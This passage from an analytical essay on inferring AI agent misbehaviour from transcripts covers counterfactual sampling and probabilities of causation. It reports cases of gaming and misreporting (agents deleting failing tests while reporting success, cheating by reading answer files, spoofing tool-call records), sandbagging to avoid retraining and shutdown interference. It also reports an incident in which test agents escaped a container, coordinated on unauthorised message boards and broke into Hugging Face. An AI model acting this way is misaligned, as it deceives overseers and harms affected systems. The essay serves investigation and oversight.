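The recurrence rate from s₁ is 12 per cent, and the effect of the line is 10 percentage points. The developer can estimate both by counting rollouts. The single-run counterfactual is harder to estimate because it concerns the draws that occurred in the recorded run. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, follow Judea Pearl in treating interventions and counterfactuals as separate levels of causal reasoning. Sampling after an intervention can only produce new runs, unrelated to the recorded one, whereas a counterfactual is about how the recorded run itself would have gone.

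Averaging the single-run comparison over all possible draws gives the effect of the intervention. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, argue that any well-defined counterfactual method should have this property. But the average does not show how often the intervention changes the outcome of individual runs. Removing the line lowers the deletion rate by 10 percentage points if it prevents a deletion in 10 per cent of runs and never causes one, but also if it prevents a deletion in 12 per cent of runs and causes one in another 2 per cent.

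### Redrawing a step without changing anything

Shah's null intervention at step 7 follows the same procedure as estimating p(s₇), so the same hundred rollouts could serve both purposes. The recurrence rate is simply the share of rollouts that end in B, here 95 per cent. For a causal attribution, the evaluator compares that rate with the recorded run, which counts as 100 per cent because it ended in B, and reports a fall of 5 points.

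The lower the recurrence rate, therefore, the more redrawing always lowers the probability of B. From s₁, the recurrence rate is only 12 per cent, and redrawing lowers the probability of B by 88 points.

The fall measures how much the outcome of this run depended on luck from that step onwards. At s₇ the outcome depended very little on luck, but the agent's decision there may still have been crucial. If the developer had forced the agent to ask for permission at step 7, the test might have survived.

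### Keeping the same draws

To find out how the recorded run would have gone without the line, the developer has to remove the line and keep the draws. A technique called Gumbel-max sampling makes this possible by separating the randomness from the model's probabilities. For every token t in the vocabulary, the software draws a random number Uₜ from a particular bell-like but lopsided distribution, the Gumbel distribution. It then chooses the token with the highest total:

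token = argmaxₜ [log P(t) + Uₜ].

With Gumbel noise, each token t is chosen with the same probability P(t) as in ordinary sampling. The noise doesn't depend on the text, so the developer can change the instruction, let the model compute new probabilities, and reuse the same noise to sample from them.

Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, introduced this use of the technique to ask how simulated sepsis patients would have fared under a different treatment policy. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, applied it to text. Storing a random number for every token in the vocabulary at every position would take a lot of memory, so they store the random number generator's state at each position and recompute the numbers when needed. A new run that starts partway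 through the text can't just reuse the original seed, because its draws would not line up with the original positions.

In one example from Chatzi and colleagues, Llama 3 8B wrote a story about a Captain Lyra who searches for a magical island. They changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest. The new story departed from the original after a few words when the model used fresh random draws, but matched it throughout the next sentence and into the one after when the model reused the original draws. Even with the same draws, the endings differed, with Lyra losing everything and Maeve being reunited with her lost love. Across 4,000 regenerated texts from each of two models, reusing the draws produced text closer to the original than fresh draws did.

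If nobody saved the noise, researchers can still infer some of it from the text. The recorded token must have had the highest total at its position, which rules out many values of the noise. Ravfogel and colleagues generate counterfactual texts by sampling from the values that remain. Because many values fit, they get a range of possible texts instead of one. In one experiment, they edited GPT2-XL, an older open model, to place the Louvre in Rome. They then took 75 sentences in which the unedited model had placed it in Paris, and generated counterfactual versions from the edited model. About 55 per cent of these placed the Louvre in Rome, and the rest still placed it in Paris.

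The method has a particular weakness for agents because it attaches the noise to positions in the text. Suppose the noise at the 300th token of the recorded run helped the agent choose the word "delete". If the agent's reasoning without the line is two tokens shorter, that noise will affect a different word. Even when the positions match, the same token can mean something else. Pona and colleagues give the example of an agent in a text game that sees a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In the counterfactual scene, the agent sees a lion, and option 2 is to face it. Keeping the noise makes the agent more likely to pick option 2 again, although its original choice was cautious. Pona and colleagues propose carrying over a description of the action, such as "cautious", instead of the token. This solves the problem in the example, but the answer then depends on which description the evaluator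 chooses.

The environment's random draws also have to stay the same, so testing a counterfactual about a single run requires exact replay. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that exact replay may be unavailable for hosted models.

Shared draws can also help an evaluator who only wants to compare rates. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) reports that evaluations running different models on the same randomness needed up to 75 per cent fewer samples to reach the same conclusions. How the evaluator pairs the draws affects only the precision of the average difference, not its value. For the line about the exit code, the developer would need about 28 per cent fewer rollouts with ideal pairing.

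### Why the outputs cannot settle the answer

Software can sample from the same probabilities in other ways, such as inverse transform sampling. The software divides the range from 0 to 1 into one segment per option, each as long as that option's probability. It then draws one number from the range and takes the option whose segment contains it. Oberst and Sontag use this method to show how two mechanisms with identical probabilities can give different counterfactuals. The table applies their numbers to an agent with four possible actions.

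| Action | Original instruction | Changed instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the developer | 25% | 0% |
| Delete the test | 25% | 25% |
| Try another repair | 30% | 25% |
| Report the failure | 20% | 50% |

Suppose the agent deleted the test under the original instruction. If the segments follow the order of the table, the number drawn must have been between 0.25 and 0.50. Under the changed instruction, deletion covers 0 to 0.25 and another repair covers 0.25 to 0.50, so with the same draw the agent would have tried another repair. But if the software puts reporting before repairing, reporting covers 0.25 to 0.75, and the agent would have reported the failure. With Gumbel-max sampling, there is a 77 per cent chance that the agent would have deleted the test again; otherwise it would have reported the failure.

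All three mechanisms produce the same frequencies under both instructions, so no number of rollouts can show which answer is right. That requires an assumption about the noise.

If the changed instruction made repairs less likely and left the probability of deletion unchanged, it would seem odd for it to turn a deletion into another repair. Oberst and Sontag rule this out with a condition called counterfactual stability, under which the outcome may switch to another option only if the change multiplied that option's probability by a larger factor than the original outcome's. Gumbel-max sampling meets this condition, but so do other mechanisms. Chatzi and colleagues cite work by Haugh and Singal showing that the condition sometimes allows counterfactuals it was meant to exclude.

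Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, with more than two options, Gumbel noise is the only possibility if we also assume that each option has a fixed score, receives independent noise from the same distribution, and wins if its total is highest. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed this model of choice in 1927, and the paper defends it mainly by its long use in research on human decisions. That is a reasonable basis for a convention, but it isn't evidence that a particular language model works this way.

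A developer can read the sampler's code to determine what it would have done with the same random numbers. But under inverse transform sampling, reordering the model's vocabulary could change the answer without affecting how often the agent takes any given action. That makes the answer a poor basis for deciding whether the instruction was to blame.

### How often the line was necessary

The rates still limit the possible answers, whatever the mechanism. In *Probabilities of Causation* (2013, first published in 2000), Tian and Pearl derive limits on the probability of necessity, which is the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without some factor, given that both occurred.

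Suppose the developer includes the line in a random half of the runs, so the draws have the same distribution with and without it. Each possible set of draws belongs to one of four groups.

| Share of runs | With the line | Without the line |
|---|---|---|
| a | Deletion | Deletion |
| c | Deletion | No deletion |
| d | No deletion | Deletion |
| n | No deletion | No deletion |

The measured rates give two equations:

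a + c = 0.12 and a + d = 0.02.

Among the runs that had the line and ended in a deletion, the line was necessary in the share c/(a + c), so the probability of necessity is

PN = (0.12 − a)/0.12.

The share a cannot be negative, and the second equation means it cannot exceed 0.02. If a is 0.02, PN is 0.10/0.12, or 83 per cent. If a is 0, PN is 100 per cent. Every value in between is also possible, because the other three shares can be chosen to fit the rates for any a in this range. The developer can therefore say that at least five in six of the deletions that happened with the line present would not have happened without it.

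In general, the lower limit on PN is 1 − p₀/p₁, where p₁ is the rate with the factor and p₀ the rate without it. The limit passes 50 per cent when the factor more than doubles the rate. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often used this threshold to decide whether an exposure was legally responsible for a harm. PN equals the lower limit if the factor never prevents the outcome. That is plausible for the line about the exit code but not certain, since in some runs the line might remind the agent that someone will check the result. Sampling each token with Gumbel-max noise doesn't guarantee that the factor never prevents the outcome either, because one changed token can change the rest of the run.

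The size of the effect alone doesn't determine PN. If a factor raised the deletion rate from 85 to 95 per cent, the effect would again be 10 points. But only 15 per cent of runs without the factor avoid deletion, so the factor can have been necessary for at most 15 of every 95 deletions that occur with it. PN would be between 11 and 16 per cent.

PN is the probability that the recorded run would have avoided the deletion, B, if the line had been removed and the draws had stayed the same. It also differs from the probability that a new run from s₁ would avoid B, which is 88 per cent if the line is present and 98 per cent if it is removed.

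*Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) narrows the limits by measuring other variables. Suppose the environment randomly presents one of two failing tests, each half of the time. The agent deletes the first test in 24 per cent of runs with the line and in none without it. It deletes the second in 4 per cent of runs without the line and in none with it. The overall rates are still 12 and 2 per cent, but no set of draws leads to a deletion both with and without the line. So a is 0, and the line was necessary for every deletion that occurred with it. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) narrows the limits by using partial knowledge of how the variables affect one another.

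The limits assume that the two rates are known exactly. With 12 deletions in 100 rollouts with the line and 2 in 100 without it, the 95 per cent interval for the lower limit runs from about 27 to 96 per cent. With 1,000 rollouts in each condition and the same rates, it narrows to between 73 and 90 per cent. *General sample size analysis for probabilities of causation* (2026) covers how much data such estimates need.

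### Four cases

The table gives four invented versions of the deleted-test example. In each, a developer could reach the wrong conclusion by only resampling the unchanged run, or by only checking whether a change to the recorded run prevents the deletion.

| Case | Unchanged rate of B | Rate after a change |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, one removable cause | 95% | 4% without the line |
| Recurrent, several sufficient causes | 95% | 94% without the line or without the failed repairs, 5% without both |
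| Rare, with a decisive step | 1% from the start, 90% once the agent has read an old note | 0.1% if the note is blank |
| Rare, with no decisive step | 1% from the start, rising by about 2 points at each of 50 steps | About 1% after changing any one detail at the start |

When the behaviour is recurrent and has one removable cause, a developer who only resamples will see a deletion in nearly every run. They might conclude that the agent deletes any test it cannot fix, and replace the model when removing one line would have been enough. A developer who only replays the recorded run without that line will see the deletion disappear, and might dismiss it as an isolated accident even though nearly every run with the line ends in a deletion.

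When several causes are each sufficient, resampling again gives 95 per cent. The developer might remove the line, see the rate barely move, and conclude that the agent deletes tests whatever the circumstances. Replay that changes one thing at a time makes redundant causes, here the line and the failed repairs, each appear irrelevant. The line was necessary for at most about 6 per cent of the deletions. But Tian and Pearl also define a probability of sufficiency, the probability that adding a factor would produce the outcome in a run that had neither the factor nor the outcome. In runs with neither the line nor the failed repairs, adding the line raises the rate from 5 to 94 per cent, so its probability of sufficiency there is between 94 and 99 per cent.

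The third case is a rare deletion with a decisive step. In about 1 per cent of runs, the agent opens an old note recommending that developers remove outdated tests, and then usually deletes the test. Twenty rollouts from s₁ would include no deletions about 82 per cent of the time, so a developer who only resamples from there might call the recorded deletion a fluke with no explanation. If the developer instead replayed the run from just after the agent opened the note, blanking the note would lower the deletion rate from 90 to 0.1 per cent. This identifies the note as the cause, but a developer who ran only this test might think the agent deletes tests in most runs. Similarly, Kimi K2.5 rarely cheated in the secret-number task when sampled from the start, but often did after one particular opening paragraph.

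In the last case, the deletion is rare and many small steps contribute to it. A developer who sees no deletions in 20 rollouts might conclude that the agent doesn't do this, although 10,000 runs would produce about 100 deletions. Replay can also mislead, because Shah's point-of-commitment rule would still select a step even though none is decisive. Macar and colleagues found this kind of gradual influence in their experiment with hints. The word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, appeared 30 per cent less often with the hint, and no single missing "Wait" explains the wrong answer.

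Reusing the same random draws can make matters worse in this last case. Even an irrelevant edit, such as renaming a file, may change a few early tokens, so that the later draws are applied to different text. Since only 1 per cent of runs end in a deletion, the edited run will probably avoid one. The developer could then truthfully say that this sampler would not have produced the deletion if the file had had another name, but could say the same of almost any other detail. The limits on PN do not help, because with a rate of 1 per cent under both names they run from 0 to 100 per cent. Comparing the rates reveals the mistake, since it shows that renaming the file makes deletions no less common.

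## What a single transcript supports saying about a system

An authentic transcript of the deleted-test run proves that the system can delete a failing test and report success without mentioning the deletion, because it did so once. This refutes any claim that the system never does this, or that its instructions and software prevent it. A thousand later runs without a deletion would show that the behaviour is rare, but any such claim would still be false.

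A single transcript can prove that an agent is able to do something, but how much people learn from this depends on what they already knew. Any agent with permission to delete files can delete a test, so a transcript of an agent doing so reveals little about its abilities. A transcript in which an agent finds an unknown security flaw and uses it to enter a protected server would be strong evidence of skill, because an agent is very unlikely to do this by luck.

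A low recurrence rate does not undo the harm a transcript records. Suppose an agent deletes a test for a payment function, and a bug that the test would have caught then charges customers twice. The customers lose the same amount whether the agent deletes tests in one run out of ten or one in ten thousand. A low rate also offers little protection against someone who can keep trying. If a malicious message makes an agent reveal a password 1 per cent of the time, an attacker has a 63 per cent chance of getting it within 100 attempts and a 95 per cent chance within 300.

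*Agents of Chaos* (2026) presents case studies of agents that had email accounts, file storage and command-line access. Researchers interacted with the agents and recorded incidents in which agents obeyed people who were not their owners or disclosed private information. One such incident can show that a safeguard is missing. But a set of incidents doesn't show how common each failure is, so it is little help in deciding which to fix first.

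*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) warns against resting general claims on anecdotes. It compares research on scheming by AI models with the attempts, mostly in the 1970s, to teach language to apes. In one famous anecdote, the chimpanzee Washoe signed "water" and then "bird" on seeing a swan. She may have invented a name for the swan, or she may have named the water and then the bird. We can't tell which without knowing what else she signed, including the nonsensical combinations that nobody retold.

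### How the transcript was found

Suppose the developer considers only two possibilities. Either the agent shows B, the undisclosed deletion, in 1 per cent of runs from s₁, or it does so in 50 per cent. Before seeing any runs, the developer gives the higher rate a probability of 5 per cent. The developer then opens one run at random, and it shows B. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of the higher rate is now

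(0.05 × 0.50) / (0.05 × 0.50 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 0.72.

A single run has raised the developer's belief in the higher rate from 5 to 72 per cent, because such a run is 50 times as likely at that rate as at the lower one.

Now suppose that a colleague searched 500 runs for an undisclosed deletion and sent the developer one that the search turned up. At the higher rate, the search was practically certain to succeed. But at the lower rate it would also have succeeded 99.3 per cent of the time, since 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ is 0.993. The calculation becomes

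(0.05 × 1) / (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.993) = 0.05,

so the developer's belief should stay where it was. The two transcripts could be identical word for word, and the difference lies entirely in how they reached the developer.

| Runs searched | Chance of finding at least one case if the rate is 1% | Belief in the 50% rate after a find |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 72% |
| 10 | 10% | 35% |
| 100 | 63% | 8% |
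| 500 | 99% | 5% |

The colleague could solve the problem by reporting how many of the 500 runs showed B. The lower rate would produce about 5 such runs and the higher rate about 250, so the count would show which rate is more likely. For transcripts shared online, often nobody knows how many unremarkable runs people ignored before sharing the striking one.

The result also depends on the developer's starting belief. Someone who gave the higher rate only a 0.5 per cent chance would reach 20 per cent after the randomly chosen run, rather than 72 per cent. Reruns soon make this disagreement irrelevant. If the true rate were 50 per cent, twenty reruns from s₁ would all be clean about once in a million times, compared with 82 per cent of the time if the rate were 1 per cent. Five clean reruns would reduce a belief of 72 per cent to 8 per cent, and twenty would reduce it to about 3 in a million.

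They would not exclude a rate such as 10 per cent, which the developer left out of the comparison.

### One incident with 1,200 agents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must attack a program through one specified vulnerability and retrieve a piece of data, the flag, as proof. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR examined about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the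 attack.

OpenAI initially supplied the investigation with about 285 transcripts, most of which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Nearly every agent in a set selected that way would probably look like an attacker, whatever share of the agents had taken part. OpenAI later supplied 1,196 transcripts that it had found by searching for any contact with the main message board. This broader set allows an estimate of what share of the agents on the board took part in the intrusion.

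That share depends heavily on which agents are included in the total. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and at most about 3.5 per cent of them joined the attack. Nearly 60 per cent of the agents that used the board joined, as did over 90 per cent of the 533 that were active during the attack and had been on the board for at least four hours before it began.

The agents read one another's messages, so these shares don't measure how often the behaviour would recur across independent rollouts. Hundreds of agents turned to Hugging Face after one had found a way in and another had posted instructions. The attack happened only once for the system as a whole, with its thousands of agents and shared software.

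The evidence that agents will set up unauthorised message boards is better, because OpenAI accidentally ran something close to a repeat. In June, agents were leaving one another messages in the storage of a shared program that supplied software packages. OpenAI replaced this program with a fresh copy on 6 July, which erased the messages. It restarted its experiments on 7 July, and by the end of 8 July the new agents had set up two boards. METR found that the agent behind the main board did not know about the other one, which was about five hours older. There were still few repeats, and they shared much of the same environment.

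### When the transcript is unreliable

All this assumes that the transcript is authentic, but agents can tamper with their own records. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained spoofed tool calls, in which the recorded command or its output was not the real one. The agents wrongly believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts to check whether they had used the permitted vulnerability, so they looked for ways to fake a legitimate solution.

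In the most advanced version, an agent broke out of its container, the closed environment it was supposed to work in, and replaced part of the software that executed tool calls. It could then appear to run one command while running another. In one test, the command in the transcript should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST".

All the spoofing that METR found was small in scale and obvious, and the agents had to set it up through actions visible in the transcript. That makes a large undetected deception less likely, though METR could not rule out subtler cases. Its earlier search for deception had missed the spoofing, and a later one still missed some known examples. Some transcripts were also incomplete because they ended too early or because a container reset erased the agent's recent activity.

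Developers can check a transcript against records that the agent did not control. METR drew 100 random messages from the message board's storage and found the exact action that had written each message in 93 cases. For the deleted test, the developer can compare the transcript with the project's version history and rerun the test suite instead of trusting the recorded output.

Whoever reads the transcript can also introduce errors. The transcripts were far too long for people to read in full, so METR had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, do most of the reading. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent submitted malicious code to a Hugging Face project under a harmless-sounding description, and the model's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR checked samples by hand but expects that some errors remain.

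### Which part of the system was responsible

Saying "the model deletes tests" attributes the behaviour to the model alone, when the whole system produced it. The table lists five parts of the system that may have contributed to the Hugging Face incident, each with a comparison that could test its contribution.

| Part | What the investigation found | A comparison that would test it |
|---|---|---|
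| Model | About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol | Give other models the same tasks and software |
| Tasks | By the benchmark authors' estimate, 30–40% of the programs could not be attacked in the permitted way | Use only tasks with a permitted solution |
| Shared software | Agents could see one another's activity and leave messages | Give each agent a separate copy |
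| Other agents | Agents shared methods and assigned one another work | Start an agent with an empty message board |
| Beliefs about grading | Agents expected a grader to read their transcripts | Tell them how the grading works |

METR gives a plausible account of how these parts worked together. An impossible task led an agent to look for ways to cheat, and the search led it to the shared software, where it found other agents doing the same. Much of the agents' recorded reasoning fits this account. But without the comparisons in the table, it is hard to say how much each part mattered, or whether removing any one of them would have prevented the attack.

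Both models behaved this way, so the behaviour was not unique to one of them. But OpenAI had developed both, so this doesn't show that models in general would do the same. One OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain why they accepted assignments so readily. METR did not have the scope to investigate this.

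Even as an existence proof, a transcript applies only to the configuration that ran. For the tests, OpenAI had switched off the safety filters that normally block hacking by GPT-5.6 Sol. METR thinks the filters would likely have blocked many of the actions in the attack. The transcripts therefore prove what GPT-5.6 Sol could do without the filters, but not that the public version would have done the same.

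### When nobody can run the system again

The comparisons in the table all require new runs, but the internal research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents was no longer available. OpenAI told METR that after the incident it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access", and OpenAI's own researchers could not use it either. The five main analyses that METR lists in its appendix on methods all use existing records, such as transcripts and messages, and none involves running an agent again.

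GPT-5.6 Sol is still in public use, so evaluators could rerun the smaller group of agents. But to restart one of them at the moment it joined the attack, they would have to restore the message board, the shared software and the other agents, most of which ran on the withdrawn model. If they replaced the withdrawn model with GPT-5.6 Sol, they would be testing a different system, in which GPT-5.6 Sol continued histories it had not written. They would also need a realistic copy of Hugging Face's systems for the agents to attack.

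Withdrawing a model that has just taken part in a break-in is a reasonable precaution, but it prevents anyone from finding out how often the model would do it again. A company could avoid this problem by keeping such a model in an isolated environment where investigators can run it. Otherwise, investigators may never learn the rate for this incident, however carefully they study the transcripts.

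### What a transcript shows about motive

Transcripts that include the agent's reasoning can rule out some innocent explanations, such as that the agent overlooked a restriction. One agent in the Hugging Face attack noted that breaking into outside systems went beyond the intended scope of its task, and continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In the samples METR checked for this, agents often acknowledged that they were doing something unintended, and METR saw none that concluded the attack was part of the task.

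It is much harder to tell from a transcript why an agent acted. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues investigated an agent whose reasoning offered several motives at once. They asked the agent to improve a Myanmar company's email to investors. A legal review in the company's files showed that its largest customer, a government agency, used its product to monitor ethnic minorities. The agent could improve the email as asked, refuse, or add a warning for the investors, which the researchers counted as whistleblowing.

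Kimi K2.5 blew the whistle in 65 per cent of runs. DeepSeek v3.2 never did in the same situation, so the situation alone cannot explain the behaviour. Singh and colleagues then changed the files and instructions to see what affected Kimi K2.5's behaviour.

| Change | Whistleblowing rate |
|---|---|
| No change | 65% |
| Harmless content in place of the surveillance | 0% |
| Ethical concerns removed | 35% |
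| Risk to investors removed | 54% |
| Company moved from Myanmar to Sweden | 59% |
| Several of these factors and the legal concerns removed together | about 3% |

Ethical concerns had about three times the effect of the next strongest motive. But the agent still blew the whistle in 35 per cent of runs without them, so they were not the only reason. The country seemed to matter very little when the researchers changed nothing else. Once they had removed the ethical and legal concerns and a hint that the company was misleading investors, moving the company to Sweden lowered the rate from 19 to 3 per cent. A factor can look unimportant because others are sufficient without it, as with the redundant causes of the deleted test.

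The agent's explanations did not reveal this pattern. When Singh and colleagues required it to justify its changes to the email, nearly all the justifications mentioned protecting investors and complying with the law, while 84 per cent mentioned ethics. Ranking the reasons by how often the agent mentioned them would therefore have put ethics third, although it was the most influential. When they instead asked the agent to rank its motives, it put human rights first, which agrees better with the experiments.

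They also changed who would receive the email. The rate was 88 per cent for the company's board, 65 per cent for new investors and 56 per cent for a company considering buying it. It fell to 29 per cent for a reporter, 23 per cent for a regulator and 11 per cent for landlords. Singh and colleagues conclude that the agent was mainly protecting recipients who had money at stake, rather than trying to hold the company to account. The low rates for the reporter and the regulator support this. The comparison with landlords is weaker evidence, because changing the recipient also changes the email's purpose, and a warning about the company's customers may seem out of place in a message to a landlord.

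Reading transcripts is still a good way to find explanations worth testing. In another of their experiments, DeepSeek R1 found a note in which an earlier copy of itself admitted to making a test too easy, to prevent the use of AI models in autonomous weapons. When asked whether it had noticed anything suspicious, R1 said no in 46.9 per cent of runs. It often reasoned that, as the same model, it should share the earlier copy's values. Singh and colleagues tested this by attributing the tampering to an employee instead, and the rate fell to 7.4 per cent. The drop was much smaller for the other models. In this case the stated reason did point to a real influence, but the second set of runs was needed to show that.

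### Asking the agent afterwards

An investigator might also show the agent its transcript and ask for an explanation. Singh and colleagues tried this with Kimi K2 Thinking in the secret-number task, where the model often read the file containing the answer instead of working it out. At the end of runs in which it had cheated, they asked whether reading the file was a legitimate solution, and it answered yes about 80 per cent of the time. It never answered yes when they described the same behaviour in the third person.

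Singh and colleagues interpret this as rationalisation, meaning that the model justifies its own conduct but recognises the same conduct as wrong in others. The wording could also have affected the answers, since a question about someone else's behaviour may suggest more strongly that the behaviour was wrong. Either way, the answers are poor evidence of what the model took to be legitimate when it opened the file. An investigator who asked only in the first person would probably conclude that the model had made an honest mistake, and one who asked only in the third person would probably conclude that it had knowingly cheated.

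Changing the task gave more useful evidence, though not a complete answer. When the program always responded correctly to guesses, the model could find the number without cheating, and it cheated in 8.1 per cent of runs, compared with 76.8 per cent in the usual version. Difficulty therefore accounts for most of the cheating.

*Model Incrimination*, a later conference version of this work, attributes the shortcuts to a disposition towards less effort. It also looks for signs that the model believed it was going against the user's wishes. It finds none, but acknowledges that other factors in the experiments limit confidence that no such belief existed.

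### Could an investigation explain away real misconduct?

Several alarming behaviours have turned out to have fairly harmless explanations. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a model that interfered with its own shutdown while working through a set of maths problems. It stopped interfering once the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority. Gemini 3 Pro broke an explicit rule to use only one tool when that tool was corrupted, but stopped once its instructions covered what to do if the tool failed. The same article cites work by Lindner and colleagues on Gemini models that recognised they were being tested for misconduct and then deliberately misbehaved. A transcript of this could look like proof of bad intentions when the model was only doing what it thought the test called for.

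An investigator who keeps changing the instructions until the misconduct stops will probably find a change that works, and can then conclude that the model was confused. But a model that has a motive to reach a certain outcome might persuade itself that the user wants it too. Clearer instructions would then stop the misconduct by removing the excuse, while leaving the motive in place. Both explanations predict the same drop in the rate of misconduct, so the drop can't show which one is right.

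In one experiment, DeepSeek R1 took a maths test after reading that if it scored above 50 per cent, it would be retrained to remove its skills instead of being released. It deliberately gave wrong answers in 60.5 per cent of runs. Singh and colleagues found that its reasoning often showed confusion about whether the user wanted it to do well. They designed two sets of changes that made the user's wishes clearer without removing the threat or telling R1 to answer correctly. Together these reduced the rate to 4.2 per cent, and Singh and colleagues concluded that confusion explained nearly all of the behaviour.

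That may be right, but one of their results fits less well. When they simply told R1 that the test was meant to measure its maximum ability, it still gave deliberately wrong answers in 34.9 per cent of runs. In many transcripts it acknowledged the statement and then reasoned that it had to score badly to be released. Singh and colleagues take this to mean that R1 gave the document about retraining more weight than the statement, but it could equally mean that R1 was trying to get released.

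A better test would keep the user's wishes equally clear throughout and vary only the consequences of a high score. If R1 gave more wrong answers when the consequences for it were worse, confusion about the user's wishes could not explain the difference. The case is weaker still for OpenAI's o3, whose rate fell from 31.6 per cent to zero with the same changes. Singh and colleagues could not read o3's full reasoning and say they are less confident about that model.

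How much a reassuring result should lower suspicion depends on how often a model with bad motives would produce the same result. Suppose clearer instructions stop the misconduct in 95 per cent of models that were merely confused and in 60 per cent of those that were looking for an excuse. An investigator who initially put the chance that a model was looking for an excuse at 10 per cent should still put it at nearly 7 per cent after the misconduct stops. Nobody knows the real figures, because investigators seldom have a model whose motives they know for certain.

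Changing the instructions can also introduce a new influence. When Singh and colleagues presented the secret-number task as a casual game instead of a serious test, Kimi K2 Thinking cheated in 56.5 per cent of runs, down from 76.8 per cent. But in its reasoning, the model more often treated the task as a hacking puzzle with a hidden trick, which probably encouraged cheating. The seriousness of the test may therefore have had a larger effect than the 20-point fall suggests.

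### Predicting what a change would do

Investigators would save a lot of work if they could predict from one transcript how a change would affect the behaviour. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether such predictions improve with tools that read a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Some researchers hope that activations reveal causes that the transcript does not.

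The researchers built an automated system called CHIVE to obtain cases with known answers. It samples 30 responses from a model to each of many prompts, and a second model searches them for unexpected behaviour. An agent then investigates each behaviour with 5 to 15 experiments. In each experiment, it edits the prompt, samples the model again and measures how much the behaviour's frequency changes. A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

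In one case, the model Gemma made a mistake in a program for generating random numbers, and the agent said the program's parameter names had misled it. If that explanation is right, renaming the parameters should remove the mistake, and an experiment can check this. Karvonen and colleagues do not treat the explanations as established, since a language model wrote them and many are probably incomplete or partly wrong. They use only the measured results of the edits.

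They then gave another model, usually Claude Opus 4.8, one transcript, a description of the behaviour and a proposed edit, and asked it how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Some versions of this predictor could also use one of three tools for reading activations. None of the tools improved predictions over reading the transcript alone. This held for both models under study and for predictors from three model families, even after many attempts to get more out of the tools.

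The tools' output usually described both the behaviour and the prompt feature that might have caused it, but both were already visible in the transcript. The output almost never included a claim that the feature had caused the behaviour. It occasionally helped the predictor reach the right answer, but it led to wrong answers often enough to cancel the benefit.

This shows only that the tools did not improve on transcripts, which may themselves be a poor basis for prediction. With 30 responses in each condition, the difference between two rates can have a standard error of up to 13 percentage points, so a single experiment can establish only a large effect. Most of the behaviours were also simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in short stories, and Karvonen and colleagues note that more complex misconduct may be easier to recognise in a model's activations.

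The result still matters for incident reports. Anthropic uses such tools in its pre-release reports to support statements about what a model believed, for example that it thought getting around a permission was legitimate. Karvonen and colleagues point out that such a statement is reassuring only if it implies that the model would have held back had it believed otherwise. They recommend treating that implication as only suggestive until someone has tested it by experiment.

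### Wording for each level of evidence

The table lists statements the developer could make about the deleted test, starting with the one that requires the least evidence. The figures come from the running example.

| Evidence | Statement it supports |
|---|---|
| A transcript that nobody has checked against other records | "The log records that the agent deleted a test." |
| A transcript that matches the project's version history | "The agent deleted a test and reported success without mentioning it." |
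| 12 such runs in a complete search of 100 from the start of the task | "The agent did this in 12 of 100 runs of this task." |
| 95 such rollouts in 100 from the state after two failed repairs | "From this state, it did so in 95 of 100 rollouts (95 per cent interval 89 to 98)." |
| A further 100 rollouts with permission to leave the test failing | "In this state, giving permission lowered the rate from 95 to 20 per cent." |
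| Consistently high rates across many projects, wordings and versions | "This system tends to delete tests it cannot fix in projects of this kind." |
| Correct predictions in new situations where rival motives predict something else | "The agent probably deletes tests because it puts a passing suite ahead of working code." |

Each statement about the system should name the model version, the instructions, the tools and any safety filters. If the developer has run the agent with only one model, "the system" or "the agent in this configuration" is more accurate than "the model".

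Some verbs imply a motive. "The agent lied about the deletion" implies that it intended to deceive, whereas "the agent reported success and did not mention the deletion" describes the same event without implying intent. If the reasoning contains a plan to hide the deletion from the developer, quoting the plan is better than labelling it with a word like "scheming". The quotation gives readers the evidence, and it remains accurate even if later experiments show that the plan had little effect on what the agent did.

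When reruns are impossible, the developer can still state what happened, in which configuration, and how the transcript came to light. The statement should also say that the rate of the behaviour is unknown. One transcript cannot show whether the system does this rarely or all the time, so it does not support calling the event an isolated incident, as companies sometimes do.
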